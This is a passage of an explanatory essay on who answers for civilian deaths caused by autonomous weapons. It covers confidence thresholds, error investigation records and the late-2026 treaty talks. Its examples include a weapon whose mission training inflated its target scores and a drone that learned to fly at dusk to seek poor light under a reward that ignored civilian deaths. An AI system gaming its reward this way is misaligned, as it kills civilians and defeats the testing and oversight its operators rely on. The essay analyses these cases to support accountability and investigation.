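A commander who sets τ at 0.95 has accepted a known error rate. In the earlier example of 200 attacks on people scored exactly at that threshold, he could expect ten civilian deaths. He doesn't know who will die, but he cannot blame the machine and claim the deaths were a surprise. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody would be responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. According to Sari, the June 2026 rolling text likewise states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

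A commander can be answerable for a death without being guilty of a crime. He may foresee ten wrongful deaths and still break no rule if his choice of τ was reasonable. In the Galić case, the trial judges held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence cannot. Whether it is reckless to accept a 5% risk probably depends on the alternatives. The commander's position is much weaker if flying lower would have removed most of the doubt without any drawback than if the only alternative was to leave a shelter undefended.

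The argument is less convincing for errors beyond the accepted rate. When civilians put on padded coats in the earlier example, the expected number of deaths in 200 attacks rose from the ten the commander had accepted to 40. In the example of learned inflation, the weapon attacked 300 people whose scores mission training had raised to 0.95, and 45 of them were civilians instead of the expected 15. Nobody chose the 30 additional deaths in either example. The commander could truthfully say that he ordered 95% and got 80% in the first example and 85% in the second.

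One reply is that using a weapon without testing for these errors is a fault. Winter clothing was foreseeable, and testers could have filmed volunteers in winter coats. A test on held-out cases after mission training would probably have revealed the inflated scores. Depending on the case, the fault may lie with engineers who designed a reward that ignored most civilian deaths, a reviewer who did not ask for a new test after training, or a commander who used the weapon in conditions nobody had tested.

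If the army tested the weapon carefully and a new disguise caused the errors, perhaps nobody is to blame for the first deaths, but that excuse soon runs out. With a calibrated score of 0.95, four or more of the first 20 people attacked would be civilians less than 2% of the time, so an army that finds four should stop using the weapon until it knows why. An army that never investigates its attacks would not find them, and it is also at fault for failing to look.

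Some victims' families may still have no claim to compensation. The Protocol makes a state responsible for what members of its armed forces do, but it provides for compensation when the state has broken the rules, and a reasonable mistake does not break them. A state that sets τ can estimate how many such families there will be and could set money aside for them before the first flight.

### Records that would separate the causes

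Investigators can distinguish accepted errors, miscalibration and learned inflation only if the army has kept the original images, the scores and a copy of the classifier saved before mission training. They also need independent findings about who died in a random sample of attacks, because the army's records may list civilians as fighters.

The table shows what they would find for people scored exactly at a τ of 0.95, if only one cause was at work.

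| Cause | Civilians among the people attacked | Scores when the saved classifier examines the same images |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted error | About 5% | About 0.95 |
| Miscalibration | More than 5% | About 0.95 |
| Learned inflation of the classifier's scores | More than 5% | Below 0.95 |

Suppose 40 of 200 victims were civilians. If the saved classifier also scores the 200 at about 0.95, mission training did not raise their scores, and a change in conditions is the more likely explanation. If it scores them at 0.80 on average, its scores match the share who were not civilians, and the training inflated them. Both causes could be present, in which case the saved classifier's average would fall between 0.80 and 0.95.

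This comparison would not detect the change in the drone that learned to fly at dusk, because its classifier stayed the same. Investigators would need flight logs and camera settings from before and after mission training to see that the drone had begun to seek out poor light. They would also need the reward formula and the trainers' count of civilian deaths to find out why.

The most important record of the accepted error is the order that set τ. It should name the person who chose the value, state the reasons and the assumed base rate, and list every later change. Such a log for Lavender, showing how many people each change of the cut-off added, would settle much of the dispute about that system. The army should also keep the scores of people who scored below the threshold, because a general rise in scores is harder to detect from the scores above it alone.

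Under the rolling text, a weapon's critical functions should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability would require records like these, but Sari expects turning such principles into concrete standards to take substantial work.

### The rules in late 2026

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's rolling text of 5 June 2026 would prohibit some autonomous weapons and require armed forces to follow the law of armed conflict when using the rest. It also calls for an appropriate level of human judgement and control, which depends on the context and need not be constant or direct.

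One provision of the draft requires "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari explains that this could mean a person must make the assessment, as the ICRC wants, or only that a person must answer for it, so the draft leaves that dispute open. None of the provisions he discusses sets the level of certainty required for an attack.

Before the treaty's review conference met in Geneva, the expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. A month before the conference's decision, a General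 Assembly committee had approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The process is therefore unlikely to produce a new rule on certainty before late 2028, and any such rule may not be binding. Until then, states have to derive the confidence threshold τ from existing law and their own policies.

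In the United States, the main policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons systems. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the department should update its definitions. Sari, whose paper cites web pages he consulted in August, still refers to the January 2023 version, which suggests the department had not replaced the directive by then, though it may have since.

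The Pentagon's separate targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, states that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. According to NDTV, it also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If so, American commanders don't yet need a τ for a weapon that acts alone, but analysts who use AI to find targets may already depend on a cut-off that someone else chose.
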